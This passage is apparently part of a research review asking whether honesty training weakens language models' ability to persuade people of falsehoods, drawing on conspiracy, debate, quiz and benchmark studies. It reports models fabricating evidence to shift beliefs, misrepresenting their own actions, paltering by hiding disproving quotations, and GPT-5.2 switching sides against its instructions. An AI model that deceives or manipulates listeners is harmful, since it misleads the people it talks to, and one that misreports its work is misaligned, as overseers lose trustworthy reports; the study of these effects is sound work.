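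The false articles strongly affected readers' feelings and opinions, but no more than the selected facts did. This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where the model's arguments appeared to be about a third weaker when it avoided falsehoods.

One likely reason for the difference is that some claims have more true facts to support them. Mainstream news contains plenty of true, unflattering stories, so a writer who wants to make a subject look bad has little need to invent more. Someone arguing that the government controls people with aircraft trails has far fewer facts to use. The studies also measured different outcomes. Allen and colleagues measured feelings and opinions, which selected facts can shift without establishing any particular falsehood, while Costello and colleagues asked people whether a specific theory was true.

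The wording of the accuracy instruction may also have mattered. It asked GPT-4o for logical accuracy as well as true statements, and a model that followed the instruction would avoid drawing a false conclusion from true facts. The selected-facts articles did not have to meet this requirement. Some of the lost third may therefore come from more careful reasoning, and an instruction that banned only false statements might have led to a smaller loss.

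*Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) found that true material has an advantage over false material. Its four experiments had 4,607 participants in total. In two, the task was to write short messages that would convince others of a claim, and in the other two it was to write messages that would attract attention. *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) reports that some writers had to base their messages on information they believed to be true, some had to use information they believed to be false, and others could write what they liked. People wrote the messages in one experiment of each kind, and GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote them in the other under the same three conditions. A separate group of people rated all the messages.

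In all four experiments, the messages meant to be true persuaded people more than the messages meant to be false. The false messages often lowered belief in the claim they were supposed to support. GPT-3.5's messages were rated more persuasive than the human ones, particularly when it was told to be truthful. GPT-3.5 was therefore more persuasive when told to use true information than when told to use false information.

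These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Fay and colleagues compared true material with material that had to be false. Costello and colleagues compared true material with material from a model that was allowed to lie. Such a model can use true statements wherever they help its case and make things up only where they don't. GPT-4o seems to have done this, since most of its claims for the conspiracy theories were accurate even when it was free to lie. People who could write what they liked behaved similarly in the message experiments. Readers rated their persuasive messages nearly as truthful as those written under instructions to be accurate.

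Whether listeners notice a falsehood probably matters too, because a falsehood they take for a fact can persuade them as a fact would. Fay and colleagues found that a message persuaded people mainly because of how true it seemed. A short message made entirely of false information may look false. In the conspiracy experiments, the model mixed its inventions with facts in a conversation about the listener's own doubts, and people judged the model that argued for the theory to be about as impartial as the one that argued against it.

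*Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) also gives reason to doubt that true messages always persuade better than lies. People expected their true messages to persuade 67% of the time and their lies 51%, but they were wrong to expect the truth to do better. The senders were human, so the result is about how listeners respond to lies, not how well models construct them.

Together, the experiments fit the prediction that a rule against false statements weakens a model's argument for a falsehood only slightly when true facts can be arranged to support it, and more when there are too few such facts.

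### From an instruction to training

GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it had permission to lie and by 4.55 points under the accuracy instruction. The instruction did not change the model's weights, so the drop cannot be a loss of ability. It comes from the model following a rule that the user can remove by deleting a sentence.

The result still gives a rough forecast of what would happen if developers trained a model to apply the accuracy rule whenever it argued a side, and users could not switch the rule off. On conspiracy theories like these, the model's average persuasive effect might fall by around 60%, and its arguments might be about a third weaker when it complied. Actual honesty training could have a smaller effect, because rules like Anthropic's exempt essays that a user openly requests. It could also have a larger effect if the model learned habits that were not in the instruction,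 such as hedging or volunteering the best objection.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the accuracy instruction, because the researchers also removed explicit permission to lie when they added it. Most people who ask a chatbot for a one-sided case mention neither accuracy nor lying. The experiments did not test that kind of request, so we don't know how far below 11.9 points its effect would fall. The participants also came from separate samples, since the researchers randomly assigned people to a side but not to an experiment. However, the results for arguing against the theories were steady at 11 to 13 points, so it is unlikely that one sample was harder to persuade.

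The comparison between GPT-4o with and without its safeguards is weak evidence about whether honesty training makes a model worse at arguing for false claims. The two versions differ because one had further training designed to reduce refusals. Both had been through whatever training OpenAI used to make the model honest or accurate, and the further training did not undo it. The similar rises of 13.6 and 11.9 points mainly show that the standard model's safeguards hardly affected its willingness to promote conspiracy theories.

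The standard model's claims scored higher for accuracy than those of the version without safeguards, by 7 points when arguing for a theory and by 10 when arguing against it. Yet the standard model was not significantly less persuasive when arguing for the false side. The first version of the paper put the difference at 1.8 points, with a confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.3. This fits the separability hypothesis, but the upper end of the interval would mean a loss of nearly a third in persuasiveness. The further training may also have lowered accuracy in ways that bear little resemblance to leaving out anti-hallucination training.

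The standard model's results are more informative. GPT-4o needed only permission in the system prompt to argue for conspiracy theories about as effectively as it argued against them, despite whatever training in honesty and accuracy OpenAI had given it. This counts against a strong version of the spillover hypothesis, in which such training leaves a model unable to argue well for something false. A smaller loss of this ability could have gone unnoticed, because the researchers had no copy of GPT-4o without that training for comparison.

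## Comparisons of released models trained by different developers

Developers train their models differently, so comparing released models is another way to look for spillover. If the spillover hypothesis is right, a model that rarely states falsehoods should be worse at promoting conspiracy theories than one that lies freely. The fourth experiment in the revised paper by Costello and colleagues allows this comparison.

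### Four models told to promote conspiracy theories

The experiment had 1,272 American participants and largely followed the procedure of the GPT-4o experiments. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side and one of four models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or xAI's Grok 4. All four ran with their developers' default safeguards, and the system prompt explicitly allowed them to invent evidence.

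The table covers participants whose model was told to argue for the theory. Compliance is again judged by the model's opening reply, and a claim counts as false if the automated fact-checker scored it below 40.

| Model | Compliance | False claims | Change in belief (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) |
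| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 (−17.4 to −10.6) |

Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro while the experiment was running, so the Gemini row mixes two models.

GPT-5.2 made the fewest false claims and was the only model to lower belief in the conspiracy theories, but it mostly didn't try to promote them, so its results in the last two columns don't show that accuracy makes a model worse at doing so. Even with permission to lie, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory it was told to promote in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. GPT-4o was far more willing, complying 85.2% of the time even when its instructions required accuracy.

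That fits the separability hypothesis, but it doesn't confirm it, because the experiment says very little about how well GPT-5.2 argues for a theory when it complies. If refusals left belief unchanged, the average change breaks down as

−14.0 = 0.214·E₁ − 0.625·D

where E₁ is GPT-5.2's argument strength and D is how far belief fell when it argued the opposite side. When the other three models had instructions to argue against a theory, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points. If D was 20, E₁ comes out at about −7, which would make GPT-5.2 a hopeless advocate. If D was 25, E₁ is about +8, close to GPT-4o's strength under the accuracy instruction. There were also only about 34 compliant conversations, assuming the researchers' eight groups were equal in size, and GPT-5.2 may have complied mainly on the more plausible theories.

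### Fewer false claims, larger effects

Claude, Grok and Gemini complied often enough to compare how well they argued. Claude raised belief the most, and its share of false claims was about half that of the other two. Gemini raised belief the least and had the highest share of false claims. This is the opposite of the order we would expect if inventing evidence were the main source of persuasive power.

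Adjusting for compliance shrinks the gap between Claude and Gemini from 7 points to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The adjustment assumes that the models' non-compliant conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, as GPT-4o's did under the accuracy instruction. With that assumption, argument strength is about 24 points for Claude, 23 for Grok and 20 for Gemini.

Comparing how well each model argued for and against the theories removes some of the difference in general persuasive skill. Claude raised belief by 23.2 points when it argued for the theories and lowered it by 17.1 when it argued against them. Grok raised belief by 20.9 points and lowered it by 18.5. Gemini was much better at debunking than promoting the theories, raising belief by 16.1 points and lowering it by 25.3. So Claude, which had the lowest share of false claims, did best on the false side relative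 to the true side, and Gemini, which had the highest share, did worst. One possible reason is that participants noticed some of the claims Gemini made up, though the researchers didn't test this.

Three models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-4o doesn't fit this one. In the earlier experiment where standard GPT-4o was free to lie, 22.8% of its claims for the theories were false by the same measure, a lower share than Claude's, and it raised belief by only 11.9 points. But GPT-4o is an older model, and it wrote about 1,250 words per conversation, while the four newer models averaged about 2,580. Either difference, rather than honesty, could explain why it was less persuasive.

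Claude's result is still hard to reconcile with a strong form of the spillover hypothesis. Whatever honesty training Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6, the model moved people toward conspiracy theories about twice as far as GPT-4o did. The system prompt had Claude give false information to people who did not know its instructions, which Anthropic's published rules appear to forbid. The training therefore did not stop Claude from complying or make it a weak advocate. As with GPT-4o, a small loss of argument strength could have gone unnoticed.

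The false side did worse on a second measure. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After they heard the case against their theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish a post opposing it rose by 22.2. The case for the theory had much weaker effects. Claude and Grok raised the share who would publish a supporting post by 8.8 and 8.5 points, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. The same conversations therefore showed a large truth advantage in what people would say publicly but almost none in what they privately believed.

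### What OpenAI has published about GPT-5.2

We can't attribute GPT-5.2's behaviour to honesty or accuracy training without knowing how it was trained. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes filtered training data and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, which OpenAI says helps models follow its policies. The training section names no method aimed specifically at accuracy or honesty. OpenAI says its approach to safety is largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports progress in reducing hallucinations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and describes a form of safety training called safe-completions that is meant to prevent disallowed content.

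GPT-5.2 was more honest in some of OpenAI's tests than in others. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons at length, for deception, which it defines as misrepresenting the model's own reasoning or actions to the user. (Costello and colleagues call their model only GPT-5.2, so they may have used a different version.) In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the deception rate was 1.6%, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, the rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. Hallucination rates were about the same as for earlier models or slightly lower.

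In one test directly relevant to the conspiracy experiment, OpenAI removed the charts from questions about charts and counted how often the model answered anyway. When the question demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 Thinking made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI attributes this to the model prioritizing following instructions over admitting that it couldn't answer.

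The conspiracy prompt also gave firm instructions, and GPT-5.2 usually disobeyed them. A general habit of candour would not produce both results. A narrower cause, such as training against promoting misinformation, seems more likely, but OpenAI has not described any training that would settle the question. If that is the cause, GPT-5.2's results show how safety policy can affect compliance and provide little evidence about the effects of honesty training.

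### Willingness: the Attempt to Persuade benchmark

The experiment with people covered only four models. The Attempt to Persuade benchmark, the source of the automated judge in the conspiracy experiments, gives a wider view of compliance. Kowal and colleagues assembled 600 statements in six groups of 100: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, statements that would undermine human control of AI, and plainly harmful proposals such as acts of violence. The tested model is instructed to persuade a user of the statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who initially rates the statement between 0 and 20 out of 100. A judge model labels each reply as an attempt to persuade or not, and another model identifies refusals.

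In 2025 most models would argue for nearly any conspiracy theory. Inspect Evals' *APE*, part of an open collection of AI tests, reports a March 2026 re-run in which GPT-4.1 tried to persuade the user on 100% of the conspiracy statements, Claude Sonnet 4 on 79% and o4-mini on 13%. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are both from OpenAI and have version dates two days apart in April 2025, so models from one developer can differ as much as models from rival developers. In *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs*, Begmuratov tested four models with downloadable weights, which complied on 85% to 100% of the conspiracy statements.

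Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested newer models in February. When asked to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15–20% of the time, up from about zero for earlier models. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests, including those to argue for plainly harmful proposals.

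These rates don't reliably predict compliance in the conspiracy experiment. GPT-5.2 came out directly after GPT-5.1 but complied only 21.4% of the time in the experiment, while Claude Opus 4.6 complied more often there than Opus 4.5 had on the benchmark. The prompts also differed, since the benchmark's prompt asks for persuasion without mentioning lying, while the experiment's explicitly permits invented evidence. That permission may have made GPT-5.2 more likely to refuse, in which case it would have complied more often with a prompt that left the permission out.

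Changing how long a model reasons can also change its compliance, without any further training. On the plainly harmful proposals, Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion about 90% of the time when it reasoned briefly and about 25% when it reasoned at length. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at either setting.

The benchmark deliberately does not measure how strong an argument is, so a half-hearted case that the Moon landing was faked would count the same as a brilliant one. The researchers tested whether the judge could grade persuasion more finely by instructing models to argue with varying intensity and having the judge identify the level. For GPT-4o's replies, the judge was right 86% of the time with two levels, 58% with three, and 2% with a hundred, where random guessing would score 1%.

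### Honesty under pressure: the MASK benchmark

MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues built to measure honesty separately from accuracy, is the closest thing to a standard measure of what honesty training tries to achieve. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, with a situation that encourages a false answer, such as a request to draft a press statement for someone who wants to conceal the truth. To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask it about the fact three times in neutral terms, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts.

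On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard in October 2026, models scored from about 42 to 96, where 100 means that the model never lied. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95 with its reasoning mode on, GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) 60, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro 56 and Mistral Medium 3 43. Concordia AI found a similar range in its own runs, reported in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, with four models above 80 and 30% of models below 50. Ren and colleagues think that design decisions and fine-tuning explain high scores better than the general ability a model gains in pre-training. If so, the scores would be a rough guide to the effect of post-training.

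The MASK score is the share of examples without a lie, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no stable belief count the same as honest answers. In the original 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, for a score of about 73. But no model gave an openly honest answer more than 46% of the time, so at least 27 of Claude's 73 points came from evasion or the lack of a stable belief. About one example in eight on the leaderboard asks the model to produce disinformation. Refusing counts as not lying, so MASK scores also partly reflect how willing a model is to comply with such requests.

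The benchmark also doesn't measure paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Ren and colleagues count only explicit falsehoods, not deception by omission, and their judge doesn't count a phrase like "some people say" as a claim. An essay could argue for a Moon hoax by citing the stars missing from the photographs and the erased telemetry tapes, and still be scored as containing no lies, as long as it never stated that NASA faked the landings.

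That may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95 on MASK but attempted persuasion on 79% of the conspiracy statements in the Inspect Evals re-run. The two tests may also have used different reasoning settings. Either way, a model that rarely contradicts its own beliefs under pressure may still readily argue for a false claim. MASK has no listeners, so it doesn't measure how convincing that argument would be.

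### Models released later in 2026

Developers' reports on newer models mostly cover willingness and deception, with a few tests of influence on people. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* compared the safety documents for nine developers' leading models. It found deception tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but no mention of manipulation tests. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported results on MASK and on sycophancy, and the Institute notes increases in deception and manipulation. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could run influence campaigns, such as one to suppress voting, using versions of the model trained not to refuse. This keeps refusals from hiding the model's ability, but the tests covered planning and running a campaign and did not measure how much listeners' beliefs changed.

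Google came closest to measuring argument strength. In its study with human participants, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed beliefs more than non-AI material did, with odds up to 3.6 times as high. The figure for Gemini 3 Pro was the same. Google had earlier reported that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that on one measure the odds of changing someone's mind had more than doubled, and that the study had too few participants to tell a real increase from chance. Google did not vary honesty training in these studies, so the cause of even a clear increase would be unknown.

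None of these results show whether later OpenAI models would switch sides as GPT-5.2 did. Someone would have to give them the same prompt.

### Why such comparisons can't isolate training

Models from different developers differ in size, pre-training data, safety policy and writing style as well as in honesty training. With four models and at least four such differences, many explanations fit the results. Claude may have beaten Gemini because it wrote better prose, gave more detail or responded more closely to what participants said. Developers also publish too little to rule out these explanations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less open about their models in 2025 and rarely report results on tests of responsible behaviour.

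Models' compliance with requests for harmful persuasion can change quickly, and for reasons unrelated to honesty. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, an update from the research group FAR.AI, the group told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about the early Attempt to Persuade results. Models the companies released or updated afterwards, including GPT-5, attempted harmful persuasion much less often. The companies may have trained those models specifically to refuse such requests, which would have reduced compliance even with no change in honesty training.

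Differences in general ability can hide spillover completely. Newer models tend to be more capable, and they have probably had more training in accuracy too. Suppose the extra capability adds 8 points to a model's argument strength and the extra honesty training takes away 3. The newer model would then score 5 points higher than the older one, and honesty training would appear to do no harm. Claude's lead over GPT-4o could hide a loss of this kind.

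Comparing models from a single developer removes some of these differences, but not enough. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with instructions to promote a conspiracy theory 97% of the time, while its GPT-5.2 did so 21.4% of the time. Between those releases, OpenAI introduced models that reason before answering, changed its safety training and reduced hallucinations, and any of these could have caused the drop.

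## Debates and quizzes: do models argue worse for what is false?

In debate and quiz experiments, the same model argues for both right and wrong answers to the same kind of question, so differences between developers don't affect the comparison. When GPT-4o was free to lie about conspiracy theories, it was on average almost as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones. The advantage of arguing for the truth is often larger in debates and quizzes, but it can come from the question or the listener as well as from the model.

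### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge can find the truth by following a debate between models that know more than the judge. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one plausible but wrong. The judge, either another model or a person, couldn't see the story. The debaters could quote from it, and a tool marked which quotations matched the text. After three rounds, the judge chose an answer.

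The researchers held a tournament among 20 versions of four models, all now several generations old, and rated them with the Elo system from chess. The ratings E predict how often debater A beats debater B:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

Each version of a debater had one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The right-answer rating was higher, and the difference was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall.

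Khan and colleagues also tested a lone adviser, a model that argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. The answer was right half the time. To make the advisers more persuasive, the researchers had them write several drafts of each argument and used a second model to pick the most convincing one. This selection increased the right side's advantage in debates, but with a lone adviser it helped the wrong side more than the right side, and the judge's accuracy fell.

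The researchers attribute this to the models' training on human feedback, meaning people's ratings of their answers. Models trained this way tend to start out arguing well for right answers and poorly for wrong ones. Choosing among drafts might then help the wrong side more because it can turn up deceptive approaches that the model would rarely use otherwise.

Models assigned the wrong answer did poorly partly because they often conceded, even when the prompt told them not to. They were more likely to concede when told outright that their answer was wrong, and Claude 2.1 was less likely to when it began by confirming which answer it would defend. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, where a plausible case for the wrong answer is harder to construct, rewording the prompt did not solve the problem. Khan and colleagues preferred the stories partly because a long text offers quotations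 for either side. They expected models trained only to be helpful to concede less, but didn't test any.

### What choosing among drafts reveals

Choosing among drafts doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't teach the model a new skill. It can only find good arguments that the model already sometimes writes. If a model produces a strong case in a fraction s of its drafts, the chance of at least one strong case in N drafts is

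1 − (1 − s)^N

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a model's drafts for the right answer are strong but only 5% of its drafts for the wrong answer are. If the model writes 16 drafts for each answer, the chance that at least one is strong is almost 100% for the right answer and 56% for the wrong one. Compared with writing a single draft, that is a gain of 51 percentage points for the wrong answer and about 40 for the right one. Someone who read only one draft for each answer would have concluded that the model could hardly argue for the wrong one.

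In debates, GPT-4-Turbo's 16 drafts for the wrong answer varied much more in persuasiveness, as rated by the selecting model, than its drafts for the right answer. Khan and colleagues infer that many of the wrong-side drafts were poor and that selection discarded them. Sixteen attempts is also few enough to meet Li and Liu's standard for a usable ability. This supports separability, because the models could argue well for wrong answers but seldom did so on the first try.

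The improvement from selecting among drafts is much weaker evidence that training made the strong drafts rare. The researchers didn't compare the models with versions that had no training on human feedback. A story usually contains fewer good quotations for a wrong answer, so a model without that training would probably also produce more weak drafts for wrong answers. The model that selected the drafts was usually also the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, so some of the improvement may come from choosing drafts that suit that particular model.

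The debate results also suggest that the explanation is incomplete. Choosing among drafts widened the gap in debates, but it should have narrowed the gap there too if human feedback had only hidden the skill of arguing for wrong answers. A likely reason is that debaters, unlike lone advisers, face an opponent who can quote whatever the wrong side leaves out.

Human judges were right 88% of the time with debates and 78% of the time with lone advisers. In 74% of the errors with a lone adviser, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of the adviser, which was the most common cause of error. The adviser had paltered: it quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. A rule against inventing evidence would not have prevented this.

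### Quiz takers with money at stake

The judges in these debates knew only what the models told them about the story. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, studied listeners who could draw on their own knowledge. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some people took the quiz alone. The rest exchanged messages with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money by persuading them.

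For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The main measure was how often they chose the persuader's answer. (Liu and colleagues call this compliance, but it describes the listener's behaviour, not whether the model did as it was told.)

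A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, but no human persuaders. The researchers therefore compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first study, on the two types of question that both studies used. The gaps in the table are calculated from unrounded percentages.

| Persuader | Chose persuader's answer when it was right | Chose persuader's answer when it was wrong | Gap in points |
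|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 42.9 |
| Humans, same questions as Claude | 85.1% | 35.4% | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek v3, shared question types | 91.9% | 34.7% | 57.2 |
| Humans, shared question types | 89.8% | 28.2% | 61.5 |

Most of the 43-point gap comes from what people already knew, rather than from a truth advantage. People who took the first quiz alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. If a persuader had sent no messages, people would therefore have chosen its answer about 70.2% of the time when it was right and 29.8% when it was wrong, a gap of 40.4 points.

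Comparing accuracy with that of people working alone gives a better idea of what the persuaders achieved. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed it by 7.8 points in each direction. So Claude moved people at least as far toward wrong answers as toward right ones. (These figures don't match the table exactly. When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy was 82.4%, but people chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time, so calculations that combine the two are approximate.)

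Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, by 3.5 points when arguing for right answers and by 10.3 points when arguing for wrong ones. Its persuasiveness therefore fell about 7 points less than theirs between right answers and wrong ones. It should have fallen more if honesty training had made Claude unusually bad at arguing for falsehoods, so there is no sign of that effect here.

A ceiling effect also makes Claude's smaller gap between right and wrong answers less impressive. Human persuaders already succeeded 85% of the time when arguing for right answers, so Claude had little room to do better. Comparing odds instead of percentages allows for this. For right answers, the odds that a quiz taker chose the persuader's answer were 7.8 to 1 for Claude and 5.7 to 1 for humans, or about 1.4 times as high for Claude. For wrong answers, they were 0.84 to 1 and 0.55 to 1, or about 1.5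 times as high. Claude's lead was nearly the same in both cases, so the comparison still shows no special penalty for arguing for falsehoods, but it also doesn't show that Claude was better suited to it. Liu and colleagues note the ceiling problem and recommend using questions that people get right about half the time.

DeepSeek's results suggest the same. Its gap was about 4 points smaller than the gap for human persuaders, and it was significantly more persuasive than they were only when arguing for wrong answers. Across all the questions in the follow-up, which included some on finance and conspiracy theories, it raised accuracy by 8.3 points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 when arguing for wrong ones. People working alone had got 75.3% right, so there was even less room to raise accuracy. The comparison with humans is also weaker for DeepSeek than for Claude because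 the participants came from separate studies.

### Confidence and distrust

Claude used fewer hedging words, such as "maybe" and "probably", than the human persuaders did, although honesty training could weaken an argument by making a model hedge. It also used more words of complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", which were associated with persuading people. Liu and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a small part of Claude's lead.

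The analysis was exploratory and pooled right and wrong answers, so it can't rule out that Claude was more tentative when arguing for wrong ones. DeepSeek used words of complete certainty even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall, so confident wording explains at most part of Claude's persuasiveness. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 from human persuaders.

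Claude became less effective at arguing for wrong answers as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 points per question. It did not become significantly less effective at arguing for right answers, and human persuaders showed no significant decline with either. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop after people rejected a human persuader's wrong answer. So some of Claude's weakness with wrong answers may have come from listeners learning to distrust it. A researcher who measured only the average over ten questions could mistake this distrust for a weakness in the arguments.

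### When a truth advantage appears

The experiments Jones and colleagues reported in November 2026 come close to the even starting point that Liu and colleagues recommend. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and in the first two experiments they got 49% right. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and in the fourth it was either GPT-5 or another participant. The instructions allowed both models to give false information.

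In the first experiment, the researchers' main planned test used a question that each participant was unsure about. GPT-4.5 persuaded people 82% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and 76% when it argued for a right one, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers pooled conversations from all four experiments, the models were more persuasive with right answers, succeeding 81% of the time compared with 71% for wrong ones. This comparison used only conversations in which the adviser's earlier record was independent of whether its current answer was true.

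The advantage was larger when listeners were more confident at the start. Jones and colleagues estimate it at about 1 percentage point for people who began 50% confident in their own answer and 17 points for people who began 90% confident. It grew because the models' estimated success fell from 82% to 60% against people who had started with the right answer, but only from 83% to 77% against people who had started with the wrong one. People who are confident and correct probably know something that helps them spot a bad argument, and the same argument could work on someone without that knowledge.

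In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a message that named an answer as correct. Among those who got no feedback on their answers, these messages succeeded 25% of the time when true and 32% when false. Conversations succeeded 81% of the time when the answer was true and 48% when it was false. If knowing the answer were enough to resist a falsehood, false messages should have succeeded less often than true ones. People seem to have needed to hear the case for a wrong answer before they could find fault with it.

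That comparison has a weakness, because each adviser was either always right or always wrong. In participants' first conversations, before the adviser had a record, the gap was only 65% to 59% and could have been due to chance. A similar comparison showed a clearer gap, 84% to 57%, in the first conversations of the first two experiments combined.

### Conceding and changing sides

The models admitted that their assigned answer was wrong in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for the truth. When they admitted this to someone who had disagreed with them, they succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 71% otherwise. Most of these admissions are failures to follow instructions rather than weak arguments.

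Nearly half of the concessions came from a single question, which asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size daily would reach half of its day-10 size. The right answer is day 9. Models assigned to argue for the false answer, day 5, conceded in 54% of those conversations. No model conceded on 11 of the 30 questions. This pattern suggests that concessions depended a lot on how hard an answer was to defend, since a general unwillingness to argue for falsehoods would have spread the concessions more evenly.

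Concessions explain only part of the truth advantage. When the researchers excluded conversations with concessions from the pooled comparison, the estimated advantage shrank by about a fifth and fell just short of statistical significance. This correction is imperfect because a model may concede when the listener has already found the flaw in its case, so the excluded conversations may be ones it would have lost anyway.

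GPT-5 didn't concede in any of its 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most concessions, but GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6% of its false-side conversations on the remaining questions. When GPT-5 argued for falsehoods, it made false statements in 96% of conversations, about the same share as GPT-4.5, and misleading statements in 84%, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's progress in reducing hallucinations did not stop GPT-5 from making things up when its instructions permitted it. Separability predicts this, although the two models differ in many other ways.

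### People arguing for what they think is false

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who had answered the same questions before learning which side to argue. On the final question, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The gap between true and false answers was about half as large for GPT-5 as for humans, but the difference between the gaps was not statistically significant. The human advisers conceded in 6.4% of their conversations, more often than either model did.

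Some human advisers had to argue against the answer they had originally chosen. They succeeded 74% of the time when their new side was true and 26% when it was false. The gap was much smaller for advisers who argued for their original answer, who succeeded 56% of the time when it was true and 43% when it was false. Advisers were therefore least persuasive when arguing for false claims they had already rejected. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard, mentally or socially, to make a good case for something they think is false.

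The questions may be another reason. Advisers always argued against the listener's answer on the final question, so an adviser defending a falsehood they had rejected was talking to someone who had also chosen the right answer. If both people got the question right, the wrong answer may be hard for anyone to defend. Experimenters could check this by asking advisers who believe the same wrong answers to defend them.

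If people are less persuasive when they argue against their beliefs, human persuaders are not a neutral standard for judging models. The gap between how well Claude argues for true and false claims could be smaller than the gap for humans, even if honesty training had made Claude worse at arguing for false ones.

### Arguing against a model's own views

On factual questions, a capable model usually believes the right answer, so the effect of truth is hard to separate from the effect of belief. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate them with moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion that have no agreed answer. They asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for their views five times per question and again in different words. They kept 145 of the 300 questions,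 those on which all four models stayed consistent.

In one set of debates, four models each argued both positions against each of the others, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own views. They also did better defending their own views when they argued alone as advisers. These results look like evidence that models argue less well for claims they don't believe.

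The researchers then had GPT-5-chat, a version of GPT-5, compare arguments that one model had written for both sides of the same question, without telling it which side the model believed. For all four models, GPT-5-chat usually rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to offer more evidence and attack the opposing position more.

So the models won more often when arguing for their own views but wrote better arguments against them, at least as rated by GPT-5-chat. Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes people more mental effort and can lead to longer, more elaborate stories, which readers may take for quality. They aren't sure this applies to AI models.

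A simpler explanation is that the debate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had views of its own. It favoured the same position in about 78% of its repeated judgements of lone advisers and about 85% of its repeated judgements of debates, even though different models were arguing. If it shared the debaters' moral views, which is plausible for models with similar training, those views would tend to win regardless of how well they were argued. GPT-5-chat might have had the same bias, but it preferred arguments against the models' own views, so its quality ratings are harder to dismiss than the debate results.

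If training had made the models generally bad at arguing for positions they reject, we would expect those arguments to be less clear and less well supported, but the ratings show neither. However, a model doesn't have to invent facts to defend an unpopular moral position, so the study provides little evidence about how well models would argue that NASA faked the Moon landings. The study also had no human listeners, and the arguments that GPT-5-chat prefers may not persuade people.

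### The claim, the listener and the arguer

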